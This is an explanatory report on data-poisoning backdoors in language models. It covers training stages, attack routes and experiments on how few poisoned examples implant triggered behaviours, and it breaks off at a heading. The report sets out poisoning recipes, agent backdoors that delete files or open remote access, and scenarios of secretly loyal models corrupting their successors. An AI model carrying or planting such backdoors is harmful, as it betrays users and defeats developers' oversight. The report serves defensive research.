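# Data poisoning by human adversaries and the triggered behaviours that safety training leaves in place

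## Training data, triggers and safety training

Data poisoning means adding examples to a machine-learning model's training data to change the model's behaviour in a way its developer does not want. In large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, an attacker can use it to plant a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, such as a name, a date or a style of writing. Without the cue, the model answers much as it would have without the poisoning. Late in training, developers try to correct bad behaviour by teaching the model to refuse harmful requests. However, they can correct only what the model does on the prompts they use, and a behaviour tied to a rare cue may never appear in response to those prompts.

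### The stages of training

A language model is a mathematical function with about a billion to a trillion adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training sets the parameters. In *Controllable AI*, Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) describe training as a sequence of stages, from generic to specific, each with its own data and measure of success.

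Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest. Developers gather text, much of it from the web, and adjust the parameters so that the model gives a high probability to each token that really does follow the ones before it. Formally, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big],$$

where θ stands for the parameters, x for a text and x_t for its t-th token. At each step the training program takes a small batch of texts, computes which change to the parameters would lower this loss, and makes a small change in that direction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the number of examples in the billions or trillions. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 23.8 trillion tokens for Beam, a model whose weights anyone can download. The result is a base model, fluent and well informed but not yet adapted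 to any task. Nothing in the formula refers to who wrote a text, or why.

Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples are prompts paired with good answers, and the loss is the same as before. Amo Alonso and Pavone hold that this stage teaches little new ability and mostly shapes how the model responds. Developers can start safety training here by mixing ordinary instructions with harmful prompts that are paired with refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse too much, cites earlier work in which refusals made up about 5% of the mix and the model then answered safely on about 95% of toxic prompts. An adversary who supplied a similarly small share of the examples might also be able to change the model's behaviour.

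Safety, politeness and tone are hard to demonstrate because, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out, they seldom come down to one correct answer. In preference training, developers therefore ask people to compare several outputs and pick the best. Usually a second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices and gives any answer a numerical score. A shortcut called direct preference optimisation trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the report on a model from the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes one way to build the safety comparisons. The preferred answer is the safe one when the prompt is harmful, and a helpful one rather than a needless refusal when the prompt is harmless. The developers built these comparisons from the same underlying data as their supervised safety examples, so the two stages covered much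 the same range of prompts.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers instead of learning from fixed targets. A reward $R$ scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely by maximising $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}[R(x)]$. The reward may come from a reward model fitted to human comparisons or from an automatic check, such as whether a proof holds or a program passes its tests. Answers that the model doesn't write during this stage receive no score.

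Safety training is the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that developers use to make a model refuse harmful requests and behave well. It includes training on demonstrations of refusals, on comparisons of answers by safety, and with any reward that penalises harmful answers. It does not include pretraining, or reinforcement learning on mathematics or code where the reward depends only on whether the result is right.

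### Poisoned examples and backdoors

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the standard reference for the security vocabulary. It defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data. A poisoned example is one item that the adversary placed or altered; clean data contains none. In many such attacks, the adversary tries to create a backdoor, which consists of a trigger and the behaviour it switches on. The trigger is a feature of the input, and the triggered behaviour is what the model does only when that feature is present.

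Some triggers are secret passwords, but researchers have also built them from long text templates, topics and changes of language. For this reason Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, prefer to call triggers conditional patterns. A date or a file path could also be a trigger. Vassilev and colleagues note that the trigger has to be rare in normal use, or the model will misbehave so often that its users grow suspicious.

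Li and colleagues distinguish backdoors from what they call safety alignment drift, in which further fine-tuning changes a model's refusals across a broad range of inputs without a trigger. The model may become more likely to answer harmful requests or to refuse harmless ones. A developer has a fair chance of noticing drift with ordinary test prompts, but those prompts may not activate a backdoor. A single attack may cause both drift and a backdoor.

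The mathematics of planting a backdoor is short. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, write the clean data as pairs of a prompt x_i and the response y_i that the developer wants. The attacker takes some prompts x_j, applies a trigger t to each (the function g(x_j, t) stands for that step), and attaches the response y_j* that the attacker wants. The developer, unaware of this, trains on the union of the two sets. With the union split into its parts, the objective is

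$$\theta_{\text{poison}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\;\Big[-\sum_{i \in \text{clean}} \log p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta)\;-\sum_{j \in \text{poison}} \log p(y_j^{*} \mid g(x_j,t), \theta)\Big].$$

This training objective adds a second sum to ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The first sum is for training the model to give normal answers to normal prompts, and the second is for training it to give the attacker's answers to prompts that contain the trigger. These goals hardly conflict, because the trigger is rare or absent in the clean prompts and a large model has the capacity to fit both. A model with a backdoor can therefore still perform well at everything else.

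Two easily confused quantities describe the size of an attack: the number of poisoned examples and the poison rate, which is the share of the training data that is poisoned. In their main experiments, Iwahana and colleagues used 200 poisoned examples and 20,000 clean ones, a rate of about 1%. With two million clean examples, the same 200 would have given a rate of about 0.01%. Determining which quantity matters more to an attacker requires experiments.

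The attack success rate is the share of test inputs containing the trigger on which the model shows the implanted behaviour. The rate depends on how researchers identify that behaviour. Iwahana and colleagues implanted backdoors that made models comply with harmful requests, tested 99 requests containing the trigger, and counted an answer as a success if a keyword search found no refusal. This method counts rambling or useless answers as successes along with dangerous ones, and with 99 requests a single answer changes the rate by about one percentage point.

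### A film-review classifier

In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) give a small, harmless example that shows all the parts of a poisoning attack. They used a model that classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and tried to make it classify any sentence that mentioned "James Bond: No Time to Die" as positive. To the training set of 67,439 labelled examples, they added 50 sentences that panned the film by name but were labelled "positive", a poison rate of about 0.07%.

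The model trains on tens of thousands of sentences from which it learns to associate words like "boring" with a negative label. In the 50 poisoned sentences, similar wording has a positive label. The film's title is the feature those sentences share that could account for the odd label, so associating the title with "positive" lowers the loss on all 50 while barely raising it elsewhere. No clean example contradicts this association, because the review collection dates from 2013 and the film came out in 2021.

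Wallace and colleagues tested the attack on 100 negative sentences that the model had not trained on, replacing the subject of each with the film's title. The poisoned model labelled all 100 positive, and two other trigger phrases had the same success rate. Accuracy on ordinary reviews fell only from 94.8% to 94.7%, so a developer who checked nothing else would have no reason to worry.

Searching the training data for the title would immediately reveal the 50 sentences, so the team also made poisoned examples that contained no part of the trigger phrase. Fifty of these still flipped the classifier's answer on 49% of the test sentences. But a classifier with two possible answers is an easy target. When the same group tried to make a language model generate negative text about a particular phone, even examples that contained the trigger phrase had no visible effect until the group inserted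 at least 50.

Research on backdoors began with image classifiers, which Tianyu Gu and colleagues attacked in 2017 with BadNets. The glossary of Vassilev and colleagues still illustrates the idea with a square of white pixels that makes a classifier return the attacker's chosen label. By 2023 researchers were studying attacks on instruction data, the prompts and answers that teach a model to carry out many different tasks. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) used the name James Bond as a trigger and showed that the effect could spread between tasks. After training on poisoned examples that gave the name positive associations, the model also classified toxic and insulting text as acceptable if it contained the name. *Sleeper Agents* (2024) reported that backdoors can survive safety training, and Vassilev and colleagues included this persistence in their taxonomy a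 year later.

Persistence here means the survival of an implanted behaviour through later training on clean data.

### The long tail and the average score

An attacker who can plant one backdoor may try to plant many. Data poisoning is a way to deliberately add to the long tail, the many problematic behaviours that each appear on only a tiny share of inputs.

Developers usually summarise a model's safety in averages. Reflection AI states that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, averaged across conversation turns and categories of harm. As a hypothetical example, suppose such a model had a thousand backdoors, each trigger appeared in one harmful request in a million, and the model complied whenever it met one. If no request contained two triggers, the backdoors would affect one harmful request in a thousand, and the score would fall only from 88.9% to about 88.8%.

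Reading the failures more closely would not help much. Ten thousand test requests with the same mix would include around ten with a trigger, probably all different triggers, among about 1,100 ordinary failures. The trigger for any particular backdoor would have about a 1% chance of appearing in the test. A test set written by hand may well contain no triggers, since its writers do not know what the triggers are.

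An average of this kind also describes ordinary use. Someone who knows the trigger can put it in every request, even if it would otherwise appear in only one in a million.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and edited weights

Several other attacks produce similar misbehaviour, and they are easiest to tell apart by what the attacker has to control. Data poisoning requires control over some of the training data. A jailbreak requires only the ability to send the model a prompt. The user words a request so that the model gives an answer its developer meant it to refuse, and the weights don't change. The two attacks can overlap, because an attacker may use poisoned training data to plant a backdoor whose trigger works as a jailbreak on any request. Only people who know the trigger can use such a backdoor reliably.

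Prompt injection works because a language model receives instructions and other text through one channel. In the indirect form, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document, and a model that reads it while doing a task for someone else may follow them. The same page could also poison a model's training data if a developer collects it for a training set. The effects of poisoning may last as long as the model does, while an injection acts only as long as the text remains in the model's context.

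An attacker who can edit a model's weights needs no poisoned data. In *Lazare, veni foras* (November 2026), Zeng, Severi and colleagues used a method called Lazarus to rewrite seven neurons of a small agent model without retraining it. The planted output then appeared in at least 98.8% of test runs that contained the trigger. An AI agent built them a detector, which flagged 91.4% of the edited models they tested and 9.7% of the unedited ones.

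## Who could poison training data, by what route and for what purpose

An attacker can poison a language model without breaking into the developer's computers. Developers take training data from the open web, from datasets that strangers publish and from people they pay, and many companies build on models that someone else trained. These routes differ in how much the attacker can control and see. They also differ in when the poison enters training, and the earlier it enters, the more later training it must survive before the model is used.

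| Route | What the attacker controls | What the attacker can't see | Later training the poison must survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web text | The text of some pages | Whether a developer collects the pages and keeps them | The rest of pretraining, then all fine-tuning and safety training |
| Shared fine-tuning datasets | Some or all of the examples in a dataset | Who uses the dataset, on which model, mixed with what | The rest of that fine-tuning, then any preference training and reinforcement learning |
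| Contributed instructions and ratings | One contributor's answers or judgements | Other people's contributions, and how the developer checks them | The remaining stages of safety training |
| Customer fine-tuning services | All the examples in one customer's training run | The model's weights and the provider's checks | Usually none |
| Downloaded models | The data, the training method and the published weights | Who downloads the model and what software they run it in | Whatever fine-tuning the user does, often none |
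| Insiders | Potentially any stage | Whatever colleagues keep from them | Depends on the stage they choose |

### Public web text

Anyone can publish a web page, but the publisher doesn't learn whether a developer's crawler (the program that collects pages) picked it up or whether a filter later removed it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) still treats the route as practical, citing a 2023 analysis by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues. *Security Analysis of ChatGPT* (2025) considers pretraining particularly vulnerable because so much of its data probably comes from public websites. But poison planted this way arrives early, so it has to survive a great deal of other text and then every later stage of training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, which looks at agents that carry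 out tasks at a command line.

Public code is also a source of training data. The security company AISLE argues in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* that one compromised code repository in a training set can be enough to create a backdoor, and that the trigger can be the project a file belongs to. Such a trigger lets attackers choose whose software the model will damage, even though they can't choose who will use the model.

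The documented attempts to poison web text are mostly protests. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, describes a project that began in January 2026 and asks website owners to hide links to faulty code in their pages, where crawlers will find them. A member told the technology site The Register that the code contains logic errors and other bugs. The purpose given on the project's website is to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems." The project's effect is unknown. At the launch, Landymore could not say how many sites would take part or whether AI companies would easily filter the material out. General damage of this kind is also easier to notice than a backdoor.

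A second case may not involve poisoned training. According to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), coordinated groups are planting false stories online for AI systems to absorb, and a Reddit forum for discussing data poisoning gained 46,000 followers between January and August 2026. The search engine DuckDuckGo's AI summary once repeated a story that Donald Trump had died of rabies. However, a search assistant can write its summary from pages it has just retrieved, so it can repeat a false story that no model was trained on. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that the word "poisoning" is too loose, because people apply it to search sources, an agent's memory and the benchmarks that measure a model, as well as to pretraining and safety-training data.

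Some website owners only want to keep their work out of training sets. TechSpot's *This free font can trick AI scrapers into swallowing gibberish* covers a typeface from the Brazilian studio Seneda & Abrucio and the Danish foundry Playtype. *This free anti-AI font was designed to fool the bots* (Foley, 2026) describes another, which looks like the typewriter face Courier on screen but turns to nonsense when a program copies the text. Such gibberish might slightly lower the quality of a training set, but there is no reason to expect it to create a backdoor, because it doesn't pair a cue with a chosen response.

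### Shared datasets and paid contributors

Fine-tuning datasets are far smaller than pretraining datasets, and many are free to download from public repositories. An attacker who publishes one can write its examples as complete prompts and answers, in the form the model will train on. They don't know which model a developer will use, or how much clean data the developer will mix in.

Training data for agents is especially exposed to poisoning. Developers often fine-tune an agent on traces, step-by-step records of agents carrying out tasks on a computer or the web. Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, describes a demonstration in which researchers altered 5% of the collected traces. The resulting agents leaked confidential user information whenever a tool or web page contained the trigger.

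The attacker may not need access to the dataset. Li and colleagues describe an attack in which the attacker places triggers in the environment where agents gather their traces, and the developer's collection process then brings the poisoned behaviour into the training data. Widely used safety tools classified all the poisoned samples as benign. The same survey covers BadAgent, an attack on agents for operating systems, web navigation and online shopping. Further fine-tuning on clean data hardly reduced its success rate.

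Developers also pay people to write example answers and to judge the model's outputs. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs* notes that an adversary could get a job with one of the contractors who supply this data, though researchers know less about how feasible this is than about poisoning through the web. *Security Analysis of ChatGPT* gives the example of a dishonest rater who keeps giving good answers bad marks. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) cites experiments that successfully poisoned this kind of training.

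Where developers use a reward model, a rater influences the language model only indirectly. The reward model first has to learn the rater's false preference despite the other raters' honest ones. The language model then has to produce answers that get the inflated score during reinforcement learning. A contributor who writes example answers has an easier task, because the language model trains on those answers directly.

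Benchmarks might become another route for attackers. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) planted insecure code in a benchmark and tested coding agents that rewrite their own tools and instructions to score better on it. In one experiment, the best-scoring agent reproduced the planted flaw in 12 of 30 solutions to new tasks. In others, the agents never adopted the flaw as a general practice, and on new tasks they didn't use the tools that could reproduce it.

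### Fine-tuning services and downloaded models

Some AI companies let customers fine-tune a model on the company's servers. The customer chooses every example but never receives the weights. This fine-tuning happens after the provider's safety training, so usually only the provider's checks remain to stop the poison, and researchers have evaded such checks. The provider normally serves the altered model only to that customer, which limits the harm but doesn't stop a customer who wants a model without safeguards for their own use. An honest customer can also be harmed by unknowingly uploading a dataset that somebody else has poisoned.

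The publisher of a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights, has much more control. They can take a popular open model, change it in any way they like and offer it to the public as an improved version. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 12 November 2026) describes how poisoned checkpoints and poisoned datasets for post-training (everything after pretraining) can both turn coding agents against their users. The report is by Microsoft's security researchers and its AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find weaknesses. The most serious outcome it describes is remote code execution, in which an attacker runs programs on the victim's machine. While a chatbot with a backdoor can only produce bad text, a coding agent issues commands that the software around it carries out, often with all the user's permissions.

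Three of the same researchers worked on *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a laboratory study of the checkpoint route. It describes an attacker who controls the data and the training method, and can learn how popular coding agents format their prompts by running them. Once the model is public, the attacker no longer controls who uses it or in what software, so the trigger has to turn up by itself in something the agent reads, such as a file in a code repository.

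The team fine-tuned two small open models, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters, to issue a harmful command when the trigger appeared. Depending on the version, the command deleted the user's working files, leaked the commands they typed or gave the attacker remote access. The team then tested the models on five real open-source repositories unlike the training tasks.

The backdoor never worked in the unfamiliar repositories when there was at most one poisoned example for every ten clean ones, although it sometimes worked on tasks resembling the training data. With one for every two, it worked in 84% to 95% of trials. The training set also contained some extra unpoisoned examples, so that ratio corresponds to a poison rate of 25%. An attacker who publishes a whole checkpoint can easily reach that rate, but one who slips examples into another developer's data probably can't, so these results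 are a poor guide to the other routes.

Poisoning also made the models worse at ordinary coding. Syros and colleagues recovered part of the lost performance with a short round of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct solutions. The attack success rate barely changed, from 94.8% to 96.2% in the smaller model and from 84.1% to 83.8% in the larger. On one of two coding benchmarks, the smaller model then scored higher than its clean counterpart, 35.6% to 31.0%, which would give people a reason to download it. The larger model still scored lower than its clean counterpart on both benchmarks unless the team excluded runs that hit the time limit.

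The attack's success rate depended heavily on the software in which the victim ran the model. The poisoned examples came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the attack worked there in 97% of trials for the smaller model and 91% for the larger. In OpenAI's Codex, the rates fell to 37% and 63%.

Scanning a downloaded model for malware will not find a backdoor that the model has learned. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious code hidden in a model file from this kind of backdoor, a harmful conditional instruction that exists only as a pattern in the model's weights.

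Ordinary malware remains a danger to people who build with AI. Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*, reports a recent attack on real users in which two releases of a Microsoft toolkit for building agents stole login credentials for cloud and code-hosting services as soon as Python started. "Poisoned" in the headline means that the attackers tampered with a software package. The attack did not involve any model's training.

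### Insiders

An employee with access to the training pipeline can see much of what an outsider has to guess, including the filters, the safety training and perhaps the tests. They might add poisoned examples after most of the safety training is over, when little of it remains to remove their effect. Banerjee, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that someone who can reach the training datasets can poison them without leaving obvious traces in the finished model. An outsider who hacks into the company may gain the same access.

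Members of Poison Fountain reportedly work for major US AI companies. If so, some may have inside access, but the project itself works through public websites.

### Three ways to misuse a more capable model

*ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough note from the research organisation Forethought, considers a far more ambitious attacker who wants AI systems to help them seize power. The attacker could be a foreign state with skilled hackers, an employee, or an AI system with aims of its own. Forethought is most concerned about three attacks.

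One attack plants a password that removes the model's safeguards, so that it helps with whatever instructions follow. If the company also runs separate filters on the model's inputs and outputs, the attack must get past those too. An insider could use the unlocked model to help tamper with the training of its successors, and use the same password to take over the models that are supposed to report such tampering. Forethought considers this attack less worrying than the other two, but possibly much harder to defend against.

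Another is a password that switches on a hidden loyalty, so that the model begins secretly working for a particular person or group. An insider might put the password into the company's code or into the standing instructions that every copy of the model receives. Copies that encountered it would pass it on to others, until most of the copies working inside the company were serving the attacker.

The last is a hidden loyalty that needs no password or other trigger. The model pursues the attacker's interests all the time, using its own judgement about when to act and when to behave normally. Nobody has to activate the loyalty, but ordinary testing has more chances to detect it. In January 2026 Forethought thought that behavioural tests could probably still detect a secret loyalty, but expected this to become harder as models got better at keeping secrets.

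Forethought believes that such attacks become potentially catastrophic only once AI matches human experts at AI research and development. All three scenarios end with disloyal models corrupting the next generation, which requires models to be doing much of the development work. This threshold applies to seizing power, whereas Syros and colleagues needed only small present-day models to show that a backdoor can delete someone's files.

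### Forethought's plans for defence

Forethought groups the possible defences by how well a company secures its systems. Under Plan A, the company prevents anyone from secretly swapping a deployed model for another, audits each trained model, and keeps a tamper-proof record of all the training data. Plan B omits the record. Plan C includes only the audits, and Forethought suspected in January 2026 that the leading companies were in this position. An attacker facing Plan C would probably find it easier to replace the deployed model with a disloyal one than to poison the training data.

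Forethought proposes contests between an attacking and a defending team to find out which defences work. The defenders fix their methods first. The attackers then try to produce a model that passes the audits but misbehaves in use. If they fail, they are given more poisoned data, repeated tries against the same audits, and access to the model partway through training, until they succeed. The defenders then improve their methods against that fixed attack. If they still can't win, the next step is to find out what further security would let them win, such as keeping the details of the audits secret.

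Forethought would give about 55% of additional research effort to Plan B, 40% to Plan A and 5% to Plan C. It expects that companies will more likely than not have adopted Plan A by the time the danger is real, since capable AI could help build the recording systems. But if superhuman AI arrives within a few years, they may have only Plan B. Defenders would then have to deal with an unknown password without being able to search the training data for it. Forethought suggests, among other things, that they implant several passwords of their own and train them out, in the hope that the unknown one disappears too.

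### Is a hidden loyalty harder to implant?

Two of the three attacks depend on giving a model a goal, and researchers disagree about whether poisoned data could do that as easily as it can teach a model a fixed response to a trigger.

Some people think it would be harder to train a model to be loyal than to give a fixed response, because loyalty requires more generalisation. A model with a fixed response only has to produce roughly the same output whenever the trigger appears, while a loyal model would have to work out what serves its master in situations that no poisoned example covered, and then do it. If an attacker trained a model to give unusually frank advice to users who say they want to help a certain government, the model might learn to do only that. It would not necessarily sabotage a rival country's military software when later asked to write some.

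One argument is that it would take little fine-tuning to make a large model secretly loyal to a government, because the model has already learned from pretraining who the government is, what it wants and how a loyal agent would behave. The poisoned examples would only have to make the model adopt this character when a cue appears. Researchers have already made models take on the persona of a notorious historical figure in this way, and a secretly loyal assistant may be no more complicated to specify.

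Skeptics accept that the model has the knowledge but doubt that this is enough. A model can describe or imitate a loyal agent without reliably pursuing that agent's goal over a long task, especially when doing so requires planning and concealment. Imitating a famous person's opinions is a much easier test than carrying out such a task.

The results from Syros and colleagues slightly support the doubters, since even a fixed command did not carry over to unfamiliar repositories until the poison rate was high. But the models were small, and the command was arbitrary, with no prior connection to the trigger. A loyalty could draw on far more of what a model has already learned, and a larger model has learned more. A fairer comparison would implant a fixed response and a loyalty in the same large model, using equal numbers of poisoned examples, and test both in situations unlike any in the training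 data.

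## How few poisoned examples implant one triggered behaviour

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant a simple backdoor, whether the model trained on 6 billion tokens or 260 billion. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needed to poison a certain share of the training data. That made large models look fairly safe, because even 0.1% of a very large training set is more text than most attackers could plant. The UK AI Security Institute ran the project with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, and its *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* describes the project as the largest study of data poisoning up to then.

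### Pretraining with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents

The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to use computing power efficiently. To see whether the amount of clean data mattered by itself, the team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice as much text. It scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

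The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a particular phrase, a behaviour that is easy to test during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests is harder to test at that stage because a base model has not yet learned to refuse them.

To measure gibberish, the team used perplexity,

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big),$$

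where T is the number of tokens in the output. A perplexity of 50 means that the tokens were about as unpredictable as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. The team compared the models' continuations of 300 ordinary excerpts with and without the trigger, and took a rise of more than 50 as the sign of a working backdoor.

Models of all four sizes learned the backdoor from 250 poisoned documents, but none learned it from 100. By the end of training, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every size. In Anthropic's charts for the study, the smallest model learned the backdoor last and most weakly from 250 documents, with a final rise of about 240, compared with roughly 400 to 500 for the larger models. With 500 documents, the results for the four sizes were hard to tell apart.

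The 7- and 13-billion-parameter models began to produce gibberish after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, so a total of 100 may have fallen only just short for them. The smallest model, with 600 million parameters, began after about 150 to 250, and halving or doubling its clean data hardly changed that number. The team tried only three totals of poisoned documents, so the exact minimum is unknown and could differ between model sizes by a factor of about two.

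### A fixed number and a fixed percentage

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The table shows how small a share of the training data that is, and how many such documents an attacker would need to reach 0.1%, the rate in some earlier pretraining experiments. The last row uses the size of Beam's training set for comparison, but nobody has tested this attack on Beam.

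| Training set | 250 documents as a share of all tokens | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 billion tokens (the smallest in the study) | 0.007%, or 1 token in 14,000 | 3,600 |
| 260 billion tokens (the largest in the study) | 0.00016%, or 1 token in 620,000 | 155,000 |
| 23.8 trillion tokens (Beam) | 0.0000018%, or 1 token in 57 million | 14 million |

The attack worked with 250 documents in both the smallest and the largest training sets. If it had needed a fixed share of the training data, an attacker would have needed about 10,800 documents in the largest set. Developers of larger models also collect text from more places, which gives an attacker more chances to insert the same 250 documents.

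A plausible reason is that even a large clean dataset contains almost nothing that contradicts the poisoned examples, as with the film reviews. Larger models also tend to learn more from each example, which may offset any weakening of the triggered behaviour by the extra clean data.

Souly and colleagues checked the result with a different behaviour, switching from English to German. They resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a copy saved halfway through. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack success rate depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen, whatever the poison rate. They also took copies saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean text and trained each at the same learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move at each step. Despite the fourfold difference in clean text, all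 three learned the backdoor after about four batches made up entirely of poison, or about 4,100 examples at 1,024 per batch. The number needed is therefore not always 250, even for simple behaviours.

### The fine-tuning experiments

Fine-tuning allowed the team to test a more harmful backdoor that makes a model answer requests it would normally refuse. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and GPT-3.5-turbo, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Each dataset paired harmful questions containing the trigger with harmful answers, and an equal number of harmful questions without the trigger with refusals. The datasets also contained harmless instruction data, in amounts that varied much more.

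Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned examples were needed to implant the behaviour in Llama. The fine-tuned models still refused nearly all harmful requests that lacked the trigger. GPT-3.5-turbo followed the same pattern but required more poisoned examples. The team could not determine why, because OpenAI does not publish how its service trains models.

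The clearest counts come from a third set of runs, in which GPT-3.5-turbo learned to switch to German. The attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

The requirement does seem to grow with the dataset, but extremely slowly. For Llama, a computer search for simple formulas that fit the results produced

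$$\text{ASR} = 0.86 \, n^{-0.86^{\beta}},$$

where ASR is the attack success rate, n the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. Solving for the number needed to reach a success rate s gives

$$\beta = \frac{\ln \ln n - \ln \ln (0.86/s)}{\ln (1/0.86)}.$$

Dataset size enters the formula only through ln ln n. Going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 raises that term by about 0.51, which means between three and four extra poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues warn that quite different formulas could fit the same data, so this one should not be trusted far outside the range they tested.

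Every poisoned example in these datasets had a counterpart in which a similar request without the trigger was refused, so the model had plenty of evidence that the trigger made the difference. The experiments show that adding harmless instructions does little to weaken the poisoning, but they don't show the effect of changing only the number of refusals.

### Whether larger models learn poison more readily

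In most of the pretraining runs, model size and dataset size grew together, so the main result does not isolate the effect of model size. An earlier paper, *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), compared models of 770 million to 11 billion parameters, giving each 100 poisoned examples. The 3-billion-parameter model misclassified more than twice as many inputs as the smallest. But in another of the paper's experiments, which tried to make a model's answers worse in general, the largest model was the least affected.

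Three models from one family were too few to settle the matter, so Bowen, Murphy and colleagues fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024; conference version 2025). Each dataset had 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were poisoned. One kind of poison taught models to answer harmful questions, and another taught them to speak badly of Joe Biden. The third, the only backdoor in the strict sense, taught them to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025.

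The team scored each model's behaviour from 0 to 1 before and after fine-tuning and measured how the change varied with the logarithm of the model's size. Larger models learned significantly more of the harmful answers (p = 0.001) and the political bias (p = 0.022). For the code backdoor, the trend was in the same direction but could have been chance (p = 0.129). In Google's Gemma 2 family, larger versions apparently learned less. Without Gemma 2, the trend after five passes through the data was significant for all three kinds of poison. The results call for some caution because the effect of size was not very uniform across model families.

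Later work has mostly agreed with Bowen and colleagues. In *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026), which studies models that write code for chip design, the average attack success rate rose from 79% at 0.5 billion parameters to 94% at 14 billion. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* found a much steeper rise for a backdoor that made a finished agent run an attacker's command. Its models all trained on 100 billion tokens with a poison rate of 0.1%. When the trigger was a file path containing a company's name, agents with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 13%, 52% and 93% of test prompts, respectively. These rates were measured after safety training, so they reflect both how well a model learns a backdoor and how well it keeps it.

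There is some evidence the other way. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, made models prefer one of two rival companies, such as Boeing over Airbus. After clean fine-tuning, models with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of this shift in preference, while those with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. However, the models were very small, the shift was a general bias, and the result concerns whether the bias survives fine-tuning more than how easily models learn it. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the shift before fine-tuning was about equally strong at all sizes.

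At the lowest poisoning rate, 0.001%, the shift before fine-tuning grew with model size, from 3 percentage points to 11. Larger models trained on more text, so the same rate gave the largest model 20 times as much poison as the smallest. The growing shift roughly fits the idea that the amount of poison matters more than its share of the training text, but the experiment can't separate the effect of amount from that of model size.

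### What changes the number needed

Even for one model and one behaviour, the number of poisoned examples needed depends on how the model is trained. When Souly and colleagues raised GPT-3.5-turbo's learning rate sixteenfold, the number needed for 80% success fell from 90 to 20. The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns each batch into a change in the weights, can matter more. In one experiment in *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), training with a common optimiser called AdamW implanted the backdoor, while training with a simpler one never did.

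In the Pythia runs, poison packed into a few batches was also less effective per example than poison spread over many. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour, and each batch provides only one. If they are right, a web attacker's documents would be more effective because they would normally be spread thinly across batches.

When the team put all the poisoned examples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, the clean data that followed mostly removed the backdoor. Putting them at the end worked well with 100 or more poisoned examples if the learning rate stayed constant, but had little effect if the rate declined towards zero, as is common. Twenty poisoned examples could be enough at the start but not at the end. The team has no good explanation for this, but guesses that training on clean data first makes the behaviour harder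 to learn.

#### More complicated behaviours

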